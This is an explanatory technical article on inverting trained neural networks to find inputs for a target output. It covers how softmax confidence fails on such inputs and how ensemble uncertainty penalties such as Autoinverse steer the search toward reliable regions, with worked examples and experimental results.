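# Uncertainty-aware inversion of neural networks: estimating which inputs a model can be trusted on

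## What does it mean to invert a neural network, and why does the result need an error bar?

Uncertainty-aware inversion of neural networks is a family of methods that work backwards from a trained network's output to find inputs that produce it, and estimate how far to trust the network on those inputs. The estimate is needed because the network is often wrong on the inputs this search finds.

A trained neural network can be treated as a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image or the settings of a machine, and computes an output f(x), such as a label or a predicted measurement. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the function, until the outputs match a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and people mostly use the network in the forward direction, from x to f(x).

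Inverting a trained neural network means finding or generating inputs for which it gives a chosen output. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, give two reasons for doing this. The first is to examine how well a network generalises beyond its training examples. The second is to solve engineering problems where the desired output is known but the inputs that produce it are not. A standard case is a robot arm, whose joint angles determine where its hand ends up. The programmer knows where the hand should go and needs the angles. If a network has learned from data how the angles determine the hand's position, inverting the network is one way to find them.

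### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

Given a target output t, inverting a neural network f means searching for the input x that minimises the gap ‖f(x) − t‖² with the weights held fixed. Training minimises much the same gap by adjusting the weights while the inputs stay fixed.

Inverting a neural network seldom gives a single answer. The set of all inputs that a network maps to a given output, or to any output in a given set, is called the preimage, and it is usually enormous. Take a network that reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns ten scores. If it had only one linear layer, the image could change in at least 774 independent directions (784 inputs minus 10 outputs) without changing any score. Further layers bend this flat set into a more complicated shape, but the network still has far more input dimensions than outputs.

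Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes only gradually when the data change. Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches*, treat the third condition, stability, as the one whose failure causes most trouble in practice. Inverting a network can violate all of them: nobody guarantees that any input gives the requested output, many inputs may give it, and a slightly different request can lead to a very different input. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a second term to the quantity being minimised, so that the search looks for the smallest value of

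gap(f(x), t) + ρ · R(x),

where R(x) is large for inputs that the user considers implausible and ρ sets how much that matters. An uncertainty estimate can play the part of R.

The oldest way to carry out the search is gradient descent on the input. Back-propagation, the standard training algorithm, computes how the error would change if each weight moved a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Williams observed in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* that essentially the same computation gives the effect of changing each input. The search starts from a guess and repeats the step x ← x − λ∇ₓ‖f(x) − t‖², where λ is a small step size, until the output is close enough to t. Williams demonstrated this on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turned written words into speech sounds, by running it backwards to try to recover spellings from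 pronunciations. The method works on any network with usable gradients, but the result depends heavily on the starting guess, which is why Lu and colleagues call the results "random inversions".

A second way is to train another network, a generator, to produce the inputs. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes one that reconstructs images from the internal features of an image classifier; it recovers colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) train a generator against a frozen classifier. The generator receives random numbers and an encoded class, and its training rewards images that the classifier assigns to that class. With that reward alone, a generator tends to produce the same successful image repeatedly, a failure known as mode collapse, so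 Suhail and colleagues add two penalties for images whose features resemble one another. The classifier assigns the intended label to over 95% of the images from the generators they use. Training takes computation up front, but afterwards each new draw of random numbers gives another candidate with very little further computation.

The third way is logical solving. In a 2024 paper on binarised networks, which are restricted to two-valued numbers, Suhail wrote the whole network as a Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form, a list of simple conditions that must all hold, and added the desired output as another condition. A SAT solver, which searches for true/false assignments that satisfy such a formula, then returns inputs that produce exactly that output. This method has no step size to tune, but Suhail and colleagues consider its computing time too high for large practical networks.

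Lu and colleagues proposed a method between the first and the third. It makes f(x) = t a hard constraint and lets the user choose what to optimise among the inputs that satisfy it, such as closeness to a reference point or the smallest value of one input variable. This takes more memory and time than plain gradient descent, but it lets the user decide which member of the preimage is returned. As usual, the optimiser may find only a local optimum.

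They also object to getting the same effect with a penalty. For a network with six inputs and one output, they added distance from a reference point to the gap and ran gradient descent on the sum. Even with a small penalty weight, the search failed to converge on the requested output within 10,000 steps. The two terms pull in different directions, so the search settles somewhere between them. The objection applies to any preference added this way, including one for inputs with low uncertainty. Even so, images often require some extra term. *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs* (2021) explains that changes too small to see can completely alter a classifier's output, so an unregularised search can reach its target without producing anything that looks like the requested object.

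### Two things an error bar might be for

People attach an uncertainty estimate to an inverted network for one of two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish.

An engineer wants to know whether a synthesised input will do what the model predicts. Here the model is a surrogate, a network trained to imitate a physical process or a simulation, which we call the true process (called the "native forward process", or NFP, in some papers). An input found by inversion must work on the true process. If the surrogate predicts that a set of joint angles puts the hand on the cup but the real arm misses, the inversion has failed, however small the gap between f(x) and t.

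The user of a classifier, by contrast, already has an image and wants to know whether the classifier's label is right, or whether the image belongs to any of the classes at all. Inversion is used beforehand to find out what kinds of meaningless images the classifier assigns to a class.

The engineer's problem is harder in one respect, because the search does not pick inputs at random. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a surrogate is right on 999,000 of a million possible inputs and badly wrong on the other 1,000. The surrogate then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on a random input. But suppose the engineer requests an unusual output that the true process gives for only 10 of the million inputs, and the surrogate also predicts that output for 100 of the bad inputs. The search returns 110 matches, of which 100 are false, and the surrogate's output does not distinguish them from the true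 ones. An answer picked at random from these matches is wrong about nine times in ten. If the true process cannot produce the requested output at all, every match is false.

The two worries have led to different remedies. Autoinverse, a 2022 method, adds predictive uncertainty to the quantity the search minimises. For classifiers, some researchers retrain the network with a garbage class, an extra output class for inputs that belong to none of the real classes.

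### The vocabulary of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more such data would not remove it. If the robot arm has some play in its joints, the same angles put the hand in a slightly different place each time, and more trials would only measure the scatter more exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data in some region, and more data there would reduce it. If nobody recorded the arm with its elbow fully bent, the network's prediction for that pose is a guess that a few measurements would improve.

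An inversion method needs to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. High aleatoric uncertainty means the result may not be repeatable, while high epistemic uncertainty means the predicted result may have nothing to do with the true process. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for the false matches above. It is also harder to estimate, because checking the estimate would require the missing data.

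A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks toward similar outputs where examples are plentiful, but their outputs tend to diverge where there are no examples to constrain them. Their disagreement at an input x, measured for instance by the variance of their outputs, serves as the estimate. Agreement is weaker evidence of low uncertainty than disagreement is of high uncertainty, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

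For classifiers, the easiest score to compute is softmax confidence. A classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive class probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of these is the softmax confidence. It can be read as the probability that the answer is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, about 800 of them are correct.

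Calibration describes a set of answers rather than any single one, and it holds for the kind of data it was measured on. It is not guaranteed to hold for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. A digit classifier can be perfectly calibrated on handwritten digits and still be 99% confident that a photograph of a shoe is a particular digit.

To test whether a score picks out OOD inputs, researchers mix the two kinds and see how well the score separates them. Two measures recur throughout this literature:

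- AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. A perfect score gets 1 and chance gives 0.5. Anything below 0.5 means that the score is misleading.
- FPR@95%TPR starts from a threshold set so that the classifier accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that get past the same threshold, so lower is better.

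AUROC and FPR@95%TPR can give rather different impressions of the same classifier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then showed it house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With softmax confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.850, which sounds respectable, but the FPR@95%TPR was 78.3%. This means that a threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepts nearly four fifths of the house numbers.

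A threshold of this sort also lets a model abstain, or decline to answer, when the uncertainty estimate is too high, though abstention is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Why softmax confidence is not enough

Early work on inversion showed a problem with networks' confidence. In a 1990 paper, Kindermann and Linden, who rediscovered gradient inversion independently of Williams, applied it to networks that recognised digits. Suhail and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that the networks classified digits they had never seen but often failed to reject counterexamples such as random patterns.

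Hein and colleagues gave a mathematical reason that covers a large class of networks. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, so f(x) = Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. All inputs with the same on/off pattern lie in one region with flat walls, and there are finitely many such regions. The same is true of networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of zeroing them, and of networks with convolutional layers and average or max pooling.

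Now pick an input x and walk outwards from the origin through it, along the points αx with α growing. The regions are convex, so a straight line that has left one cannot come back into it. Since there are finitely many, the walk crosses finitely many walls and then stays in one last region for good. There the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The gap between two classes k and l is therefore

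α⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ + (aₖ − aₗ),

and apart from the constant at the end it grows in proportion to distance. Softmax depends only on such gaps. As the leading class pulls away from the others, its confidence tends to 1.

Softmax confidence can grow quickly as an input moves away from the origin. In a two-class model whose logit gap is 0.5 times the distance from the origin, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). At distance 1 the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, even though the input has only become larger and contains no new evidence for the class.

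The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical within a region, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds for almost any x, except in directions where the two leading classes tie exactly.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides all logits by a constant T, but it does not solve the problem. In the example above, T = 10 lowers the confidence at distance 10 to 62%, but the confidence at distance 100 is still 99.3%. Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold also fails, because these inputs receive very high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the outputs can solve the problem.

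The same paper also proves that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training points, behave in the opposite way, so the result does not hold for classifiers in general. Far from all the data, every score in these networks approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K for each of K classes. Softmax on a ReLU network compares the classes only with one another and does not measure how far the input lies from the training data.

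### Images cannot go to infinity

The proof requires inputs that can be arbitrarily far from the origin, but pixel values are bounded. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a 784-pixel image can be at most √784 = 28 units from the origin, a distance reached by the all-white image. So the limit does not apply directly to images, as both Hein and colleagues and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) state explicitly. Experiments are needed to determine whether confidence becomes extreme within the valid pixel range.

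Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for MNIST handwritten digits, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Most of the scaled images fell outside the permitted range of pixel values. But when the researchers projected scaled noise back into that range, the classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset.

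The second experiment is effectively inversion, though it isn't called that. It starts from smoothed noise and uses a gradient search to change each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's confidence in any class.

| Trained on | Mean confidence, own test images | Mean confidence, noise | Mean confidence, noise after search | AUROC after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 0.031 |
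| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 0.000 |

Before the search, confidence helps somewhat to tell noise from real images, because the digit classifier is less than half as confident about noise as it is about digits. After the search, confidence is misleading. The SVHN classifier's AUROC of 0.004 means that in 996 of 1,000 random pairs, it is more confident about the noise than about the genuine house number.

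Training can partly change this. Hein and colleagues first mixed noise images into the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. Confidence on fresh noise fell to the minimum, but for every dataset except MNIST, a search starting from noise still found images with about 95% confidence or more. They then ran the search during training and taught the network to have low confidence on whatever it found, a method they call ACET. The AUROC after the search rose to at least 0.99 on all four datasets, even when the test-time search was five times as long as the one used in training, and test error hardly changed. However, the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, and the gains on ordinary photographs were uneven. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 against house numbers but fell from 0.872 to 0.858 against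 photographs of classrooms. The theorem also still applies to ACET, and on SVHN, half of the noise images that they scaled up and projected back still received more than 95% confidence.

### Counterfeits

More recently, Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, adapted the generator method to search deliberately for confident mistakes. The generator produces what this literature calls counterfeits, which are synthetic inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence even though they are unlike the training data. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a fairly simple convolutional classifier in the normal way, froze it, and trained a generator against it.

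The change from the earlier method lies in what the generator receives as its instruction. Previously it was a soft vector, a random set of class probabilities that might put 40% on one class and spread the rest, and an image counted as a success if the classifier's output resembled that spread. Moderate confidence was therefore often the right result. Suhail and Sethi replace the soft vector with a one-hot vector, which puts 1 on the chosen class and 0 on all others, and they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that vector and the classifier's output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Against a one-hot vector it reduces to −log q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class, and it reaches zero only when q is 1. That happens to be the same expression as the cross-entropy term already in their loss,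 so the KL term mostly adds weight, and the new target probably does the real work. (In describing the experiments they still mention random softmaxed vectors, apparently a leftover from the earlier paper.)

Suhail and Sethi's generator produced images for all ten classes of each dataset that look nothing like digits, clothes or photographs of animals, yet the classifier was "near perfectly confident" about them. This is convincing evidence that such images exist. Suhail and Sethi show example images with their confidence values, but do not report what share of the generated images reaches a given confidence, any measure of how far the images lie from the training data, or how a second score, such as ensemble disagreement, would have rated them. Their results show that softmax confidence can fail completely on inputs built to defeat it, but not how often it fails on naturally occurring inputs.

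Their classifiers use leaky ReLUs, so they fall within the class that Hein and colleagues analysed. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks without ReLUs can also give high scores to images that look like noise. Pattichis and colleagues inverted fully connected digit classifiers that use SELU, an activation function that never gives two inputs the same output and can therefore be undone. They worked back layer by layer, adding random changes that do not affect each linear layer's output. They also inverted two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, using a root-finding algorithm that starts from a random image. Every image they show scores at least 0.9 for its target digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images for the one-layer network still bear some resemblance to digits, but those for networks with two or more layers look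 like random noise. The images for the more accurate transformer, which classified 99.8% of its validation digits correctly, look the most random. Pattichis and colleagues judge the randomness by eye, on one image per digit and network, so their results only suggest a link with accuracy or size.

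## How can uncertainty steer the search for an input?

An engineer who inverts a surrogate can add the surrogate's uncertainty to the quantity the search minimises. This penalises inputs on which the surrogate is probably wrong, so the search tends to end where the surrogate has plenty of data. Ansari, Seidel and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Autoinverse* and tried it on a robot arm, a colour printer and a soft robot. Their method extends the older neural adjoint method.

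### The neural adjoint and where it goes wrong

In *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020) gave the name neural adjoint to gradient inversion of a surrogate. The method searches for an input x that minimises the squared gap ‖f(x) − y*‖² between the surrogate's output and a target y*. Many starting points don't lead to a good solution, so they run a thousand searches at once, rank the results by the error calculated with the surrogate, and send only the best few to the simulator that the surrogate approximates. Across four benchmark tasks, the neural adjoint almost always gave the most accurate answers of the six methods compared, but it was also the slowest. On the hardest task, designing a material with a chosen reflection spectrum, it took 46 seconds to produce 1,000 solutions, while the other five took half a second or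 less.

Without a constraint on the search, the neural adjoint often returns inputs from outside the range of the training data. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a small network fitted to a sine curve between −π and π. Training does not constrain the network's output outside that range. In one training run, the output there stayed near zero and the search caused no problems. In another, the output continued as a sloping straight line at each end. These lines passed through the requested values, so the search returned inputs where the network matched the request exactly, but the error on the real sine curve was 0.7.

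Their remedy is a boundary loss, an extra term for each input variable:

ReLU(|x − μ| − R/2),

where μ is the mean of that variable in the training data and R is its range. The term is zero inside the range and grows steadily outside it. For an input that runs from 0 to 1 with mean 0.5, the boundary loss is 0 at x = 0.9 and 0.3 at x = 1.3. On a ballistics task, where the inputs describe a throw and the output is where the object lands, adding the term cut the error from 4.78 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, taking the best of 200 attempts. On a robot arm it helped much less, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁷.

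The boundary loss treats the training data as a box and the surrogate as equally accurate everywhere inside it, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Real data can have gaps or regions of bad measurements inside the box, where the boundary loss is zero. In principle, an uncertainty estimate can identify these regions.

### Two penalties from one ensemble

Ansari and colleagues replace the single surrogate with a deep ensemble and minimise

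‖F(x) − y*‖² + α·A(x) + β·E(x).

F(x) is the average of the members' predictions, A(x) is the aleatoric uncertainty, E(x) is the epistemic uncertainty, and α and β are weights that the user sets.

Both penalties come from the same ensemble. Each member m outputs two numbers for an input, a predicted value μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x) that states how much scatter to expect around it. The members learn the variance by minimising

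½ log σₘ² + (y − μₘ)² / (2σₘ²)

over the training examples. A large variance makes the right-hand term small but costs something in the logarithm. For a given error the sum is lowest when σₘ² equals the squared error. Where the data are noisy, then, a member does best by reporting a variance about as large as the scatter it cannot predict.

To combine the members, imagine picking one at random and drawing a value from its distribution. The variance of that value is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For member m the mean square is σₘ² + μₘ², so with M members the total variance is

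(1/M) Σ(σₘ² + μₘ²) − F² = (1/M) Σσₘ² + [(1/M) Σμₘ² − F²].

The sum of the σₘ² terms divided by M is A, the mean of the members' variances. The bracket is E, the variance of the members' means. If all members predict the same value, E is zero however noisy the data are. If they confidently predict different values, A is small and E is large. The formula is standard. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025), for example, uses it for surrogates of heat transport.

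Each step of the search now computes gradients through every member. Ansari and colleagues used ten members, and inverting a batch of 1,000 robot-arm targets took 1,075 seconds, compared with 374 for the plain neural adjoint. Both times count the 50 random restarts as if they ran one after another.

### An example with three members

In this example, an ensemble has three members, the target is 2, α = 1 and β = 10. Each member predicts a variance of 0.01 for every input.

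| Input | Members' predictions | Squared gap | α·A | β·E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 6.667 | 6.677 |
| C | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

The average prediction is exactly 2 at both A and B, so plain inversion cannot distinguish between them. The penalty is about 0.08 at A and 6.68 at B, so including it in the search selects A.

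The average prediction at input C misses the target by 0.2, yet C's total is lower than A's because the members agree completely. With β = 1, the total at A falls to 0.017 and A ranks first again. So β determines how large a miss agreement can offset. Lu and colleagues objected to penalties in general because of this conflict between hitting the target and keeping the members in agreement.

Now suppose that at a fourth input all three members predict 2.0 but the true process gives 3. The total there is 0.01, the lowest of the four. E measures disagreement, so it does not capture mistakes the members share. A search that minimises E may even favour such inputs.

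### Training an inverse network once

The neural adjoint runs a new search for every target. A tandem network avoids this because it uses a second network g, trained to map each target directly to an input.

The obvious way to train g is to swap inputs and outputs in the training data, and it fails when several inputs give the same output. A robot arm can often reach a point with its elbow up or with its elbow down. A network that learns from both kinds of example by least squares tends towards their average, and the average pose usually misses the point. In a tandem network the inverse network g sits in front of a frozen surrogate f, and training minimises

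‖f(g(y*)) − y*‖².

This loss rewards g for any input that f predicts will give the right output, so g can learn just one of the possible inputs for each target and return only that one.

Ansari and colleagues make the tandem network uncertainty-aware by replacing f with the ensemble average and adding the same two penalties, evaluated at g(y*). This lengthens training but does not slow the trained network. For the robot arm, the inverse network took about 1,100 seconds to train instead of 180, but then produced inputs for all 1,000 targets in about four milliseconds, as fast as the version without penalties.

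### The robot arm

The arm's input settings are the position of its base along a line and the angles of its three joints. The output is the position of its tip. A formula gives the true tip position for any settings, so Ansari and colleagues could check every answer exactly. They trained the surrogates on 10,000 random settings and requested 1,000 random tip positions.

| Method | Error on the surrogate | Error on the true process |
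|---|---|---|
| Neural adjoint | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neural adjoint, ensemble without penalties | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neural adjoint, ensemble with penalties | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tandem | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.42 × 10⁻³ |
| Tandem with penalties | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Globally optimal solver | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

The penalised search had 46 times the error of the plain neural adjoint on the surrogate, but 100 times less error on the arm. Most of that improvement came from the penalties. Averaging ten networks without penalties cut the true error by a factor of about 3, and adding the penalties cut it by a further factor of 36.

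With the penalties, the surrogate error also became a better guide to the true error. The true error was 3.5 times the surrogate error, compared with about 16,000 times for the plain neural adjoint, where the surrogate error was nearly useless for judging whether the search had succeeded.

The globally optimal solver uses the linear regions of ReLU networks, as Hein and colleagues' proof does. It searches all of them for the best input with a mixed-integer program, which combines linear equations with on/off choices. Its inputs matched every target perfectly on the surrogate but had a larger true error, measured on the real arm, than those from the plain neural adjoint. Part of that error probably comes from the surrogate's small size. The solver cannot handle large networks, so its surrogate had about 11,000 parameters, while most of the others had around 3 million. An invertible network,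 which runs exactly in both directions, had the largest true error of all, 9.5 × 10⁻³.

The hundredfold gain is less impressive than it looks, partly because the neural adjoint in this comparison appears to lack its boundary loss. Ansari and colleagues define it by the squared gap alone and list a version with the boundary loss separately in a later test. The omission probably matters little here, because the boundary loss did little for the arm in Ren and colleagues' own experiments.

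Their experiments also suggest that the penalties may not always be needed. Even without a boundary loss, they reached an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on the same task by trying 200 candidates on the true process and keeping the best, compared with 3.21 × 10⁻⁶ for the penalised search. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. But if checking a candidate takes almost no effort, as with a formula, checking many of them may work as well as the penalties. The penalties should be most useful when each check requires a day of simulation or work in a workshop.

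The user also has to choose α and β. Ansari and colleagues tuned them by hand, trying the pairs (0.1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 100) and then making two finer adjustments, typically using a tenth of the targets. They allowed a similar amount of tuning for the competing methods. On the printer, they varied each weight over a much wider range and found that the true error stayed close to its best value across about three orders of magnitude, so the exact choice seems to matter little within that range. Very large weights make the results worse because the target then stops influencing the search.

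### Missing and noisy data

The printer experiment tests whether the penalties respond to faults in the training data. The inputs are the densities of eight inks, and the output is a spectrum of 31 numbers. Several inks are lighter versions of others, so many mixtures give nearly the same colour. Ansari and colleagues used the spectra of the 3,568 distinct colours in a painting as targets.

They trained the surrogates on three datasets. The standard one included each ink at densities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The sparse one had no samples with a light cyan density above 0.1. For the noisy one, they added random noise to the spectra of samples with a light cyan density above 0.4. They then counted the colours for which each search used a density of at least 0.4.

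| Training data | Light cyan, with penalties | Cyan, with penalties | Light cyan, neural adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 437 | 186 | 865 |
| Sparse | 0 | 316 | 1,604 |
| Noisy | 0 | 263 | 1,029 |

With penalties, the search stopped using light cyan and used more ordinary cyan instead. The neural adjoint used light cyan nearly twice as often once the data on it was missing, presumably because little constrained the surrogate's predictions there. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that both penalties work as intended: missing samples raise the epistemic term, and noisy samples raise the aleatoric one.

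Giving up light cyan did not reduce accuracy: the error was 6.3 × 10⁻³ with the standard data, 5.6 × 10⁻³ with the sparse data and 6.1 × 10⁻³ with the noisy data. But the printer had a substitute ink. The experiment doesn't test colours that can only be made with a lot of light cyan, for which the penalised search would have to miss the target or accept the uncertainty.

The result also depends on how varied the ensemble is. The ten members used six different activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside a network, because networks with different activation functions tend to extrapolate differently. When Ansari and colleagues used ReLU for all ten, the search on sparse data still chose high densities of light cyan about 19 times out of 3,568. Each time, the ten networks made similar predictions in a region where they had no training data. The true error also fell as the number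 of members rose from two to ten.

The soft robot is a flexible body with 40 edges, each of which can contract or expand. A finite-element simulation, which divides the body into small pieces and solves the physics for each, serves as the true process. Ansari and colleagues either left out all training samples in which edge 16 expands or added noise to the resulting shapes. Across 1,000 targets, the penalised search never expanded edge 16 when those samples were noisy and seldom did when they were missing. The other edges they plot both contracted and expanded.

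In the robot experiment, the penalties also helped with bad starting guesses. Ansari and colleagues started some searches far outside the range of plausible settings. The neural adjoint, even with a term that favours smooth shapes, ended in distorted bodies that scored well on both the surrogate and the smoothness term. The penalised search recovered without any smoothness term. Far from the data, the epistemic penalty is by far the largest part of the objective, so descent first reduces disagreement, which leads back towards the data. The gap to the target starts to matter only after that. This relies on disagreement growing with distance from the data, which usually happens with a varied ensemble but isn't guaranteed.

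### Reproducing a painting

The error in reproducing the whole painting on the simulated printer was 0.1400 for the neural adjoint, 0.1187 with an ensemble and no penalties, 0.1148 with the boundary loss, and 0.0087 with the uncertainty penalties.

Much of this gap arises because the neural adjoint often produced ink densities outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Ansari and colleagues clipped these to the nearest printable value before simulating the print, which can make a correct mixture quite wrong. The penalised search mostly stayed within the range because the ensemble members' predictions diverge outside it. The boundary loss was also meant to keep the search in range, but it only partly succeeded, even after tuning. None of the versions they compare builds the limits into the search itself, for example by passing each density through a function that can only return values from 0 to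 1. Including such a version would make the comparison fairer and would probably close some of the gap.

Uncertainty penalties also helped the tandem network, reducing its error from 0.1683 for the plain version to 0.0034. Earlier printing researchers had designed a penalty on the amounts of ink, and it reduced the error to 0.0034 as well. The uncertainty estimate therefore only matched expert knowledge on this task, but it is still useful to an engineer who has no expert-designed penalty.

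Ansari and colleagues simulated the printer in these tests with an ensemble of 20 neural networks, which they trained on 40,000 measured colour patches, and did not print the answers on a real printer. The accuracy of this simulated printer affects the painting errors but not the counts of light cyan. Networks trained on similar patches may interpolate between them in similar ways, which would make a surrogate look more accurate than it would in real prints. Ren and colleagues had recognised the same risk in their material-design benchmark, where an ensemble also replaced the simulator. They tried to reduce it by using larger, more varied networks in the ensemble and training them on far more data. Of the three applications in *Autoinverse*, the soft robot has the most independent check, though that check is also a simulation.

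### Evidence from other groups

A limited search found no independent replications of these experiments, though some may exist. Some later work by other groups is relevant to the method's assumptions.

*Dflow-SUR* (2025) supports the diagnosis behind Autoinverse. Its generator turns random noise into an aerodynamic shape over many small steps, while a surrogate's gradients guide it towards the desired performance. The researchers estimated the surrogate's uncertainty by repeating each prediction 20 times with a random 1% of its neurons switched off and taking the standard deviation. An earlier guidance method, which applied the surrogate to partly generated designs, passed through regions of high uncertainty where the surrogate's gradients were unreliable. With the new method, the designs' uncertainty stayed close to that of the training data. This is evidence for the problem more than for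 the penalty, because the researchers used the uncertainty estimate to diagnose the search and did not add it to the objective.

Evidence on ensemble disagreement is less favourable. In *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026) found that choosing the generated design with the lowest ensemble variance often gave worse results than choosing one at random, though their ensembles were of generative models rather than ordinary surrogates.

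Other methods avoid the weighted sum. Ansari and colleagues themselves suggest computing the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and uncertainty and letting the user choose a point on it. *Accelerating Bayesian inverse design in computational fluid dynamics using neural operators* (2026) instead computes a probability distribution over nozzle shapes. Using a surrogate in place of the full flow simulation reduces the computation more than a thousandfold. The user gets a range of plausible nozzles and does not have to decide how to weigh error against disagreement.

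### When the answer lies outside the data

Autoinverse looks for solutions near reliable training data. This suits an engineer who needs an ink mixture that works today, but it is a poor fit for a designer who wants something new, because the uncertainty penalty pushes the search away from designs unlike those in the training data.

One way around this is to reward uncertainty, rather than penalize it, when collecting data. The engineer looks for inputs where the surrogate is most uncertain, runs the simulator there, and retrains the surrogate. This is a form of active learning. In *AutoTandemML*, Grbcic, Müller and de Jong (2025) used it to choose the training data for tandem networks, which they then trained without an uncertainty penalty. They compared it with four other sampling methods on three tasks, repeating each experiment 30 times.

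Active learning gave the best average results on two of the three tasks. It gained most on finding laser settings that give a metal surface a desired pattern of heat emission, where its average R² with 300 training samples was 0.82, against 0.61 for the next best method. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) The worst of its 30 runs reached 0.70, while each of the other four methods had at least one run below zero. On the third task, reconstructing the values along the edge of a region from measurements inside it, a method that spreads samples far apart had a lower average error, 0.91 against 0.98. Grbcic and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a deep ensemble on this task and with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the other two. Their "true process" was again a surrogate on every task, so these results have the same weakness as the printer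 results.

*Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) applies the same loop to devices that produce tiny droplets, using physical criteria to help choose among the uncertain regions. *Gradient-Informed Bayesian and Interior Point Optimization for Efficient Inverse Design in Nanophotonics* (2026) uses a single score that rewards both a good predicted result and high ensemble variance. Collecting data where the ensemble disagrees is compatible with Autoinverse, because an engineer could do that first and then penalise disagreement when choosing a design to build.

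### Physical laws as a measure of uncertainty

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) change the uncertainty estimate itself. They design frequency-selective surfaces, patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each design is a symmetrical grid of 18 by 18 pixels, so there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible designs. Simulating 10,000 of them for the training data took around two months.

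Their surrogate predicts how much of a wave the surface transmits (T) and how much it reflects (R), both as complex numbers. Electromagnetic theory requires that T = 1 + R for these surfaces. The surrogate does not know this rule, so its predictions can break it, and the uncertainty score is the size of the violation:

|Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|.

The score needs one network instead of ten. On 1,000 test designs, it correlated with the surrogate's actual error about as well as ensemble disagreement did. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.75 for both measures.

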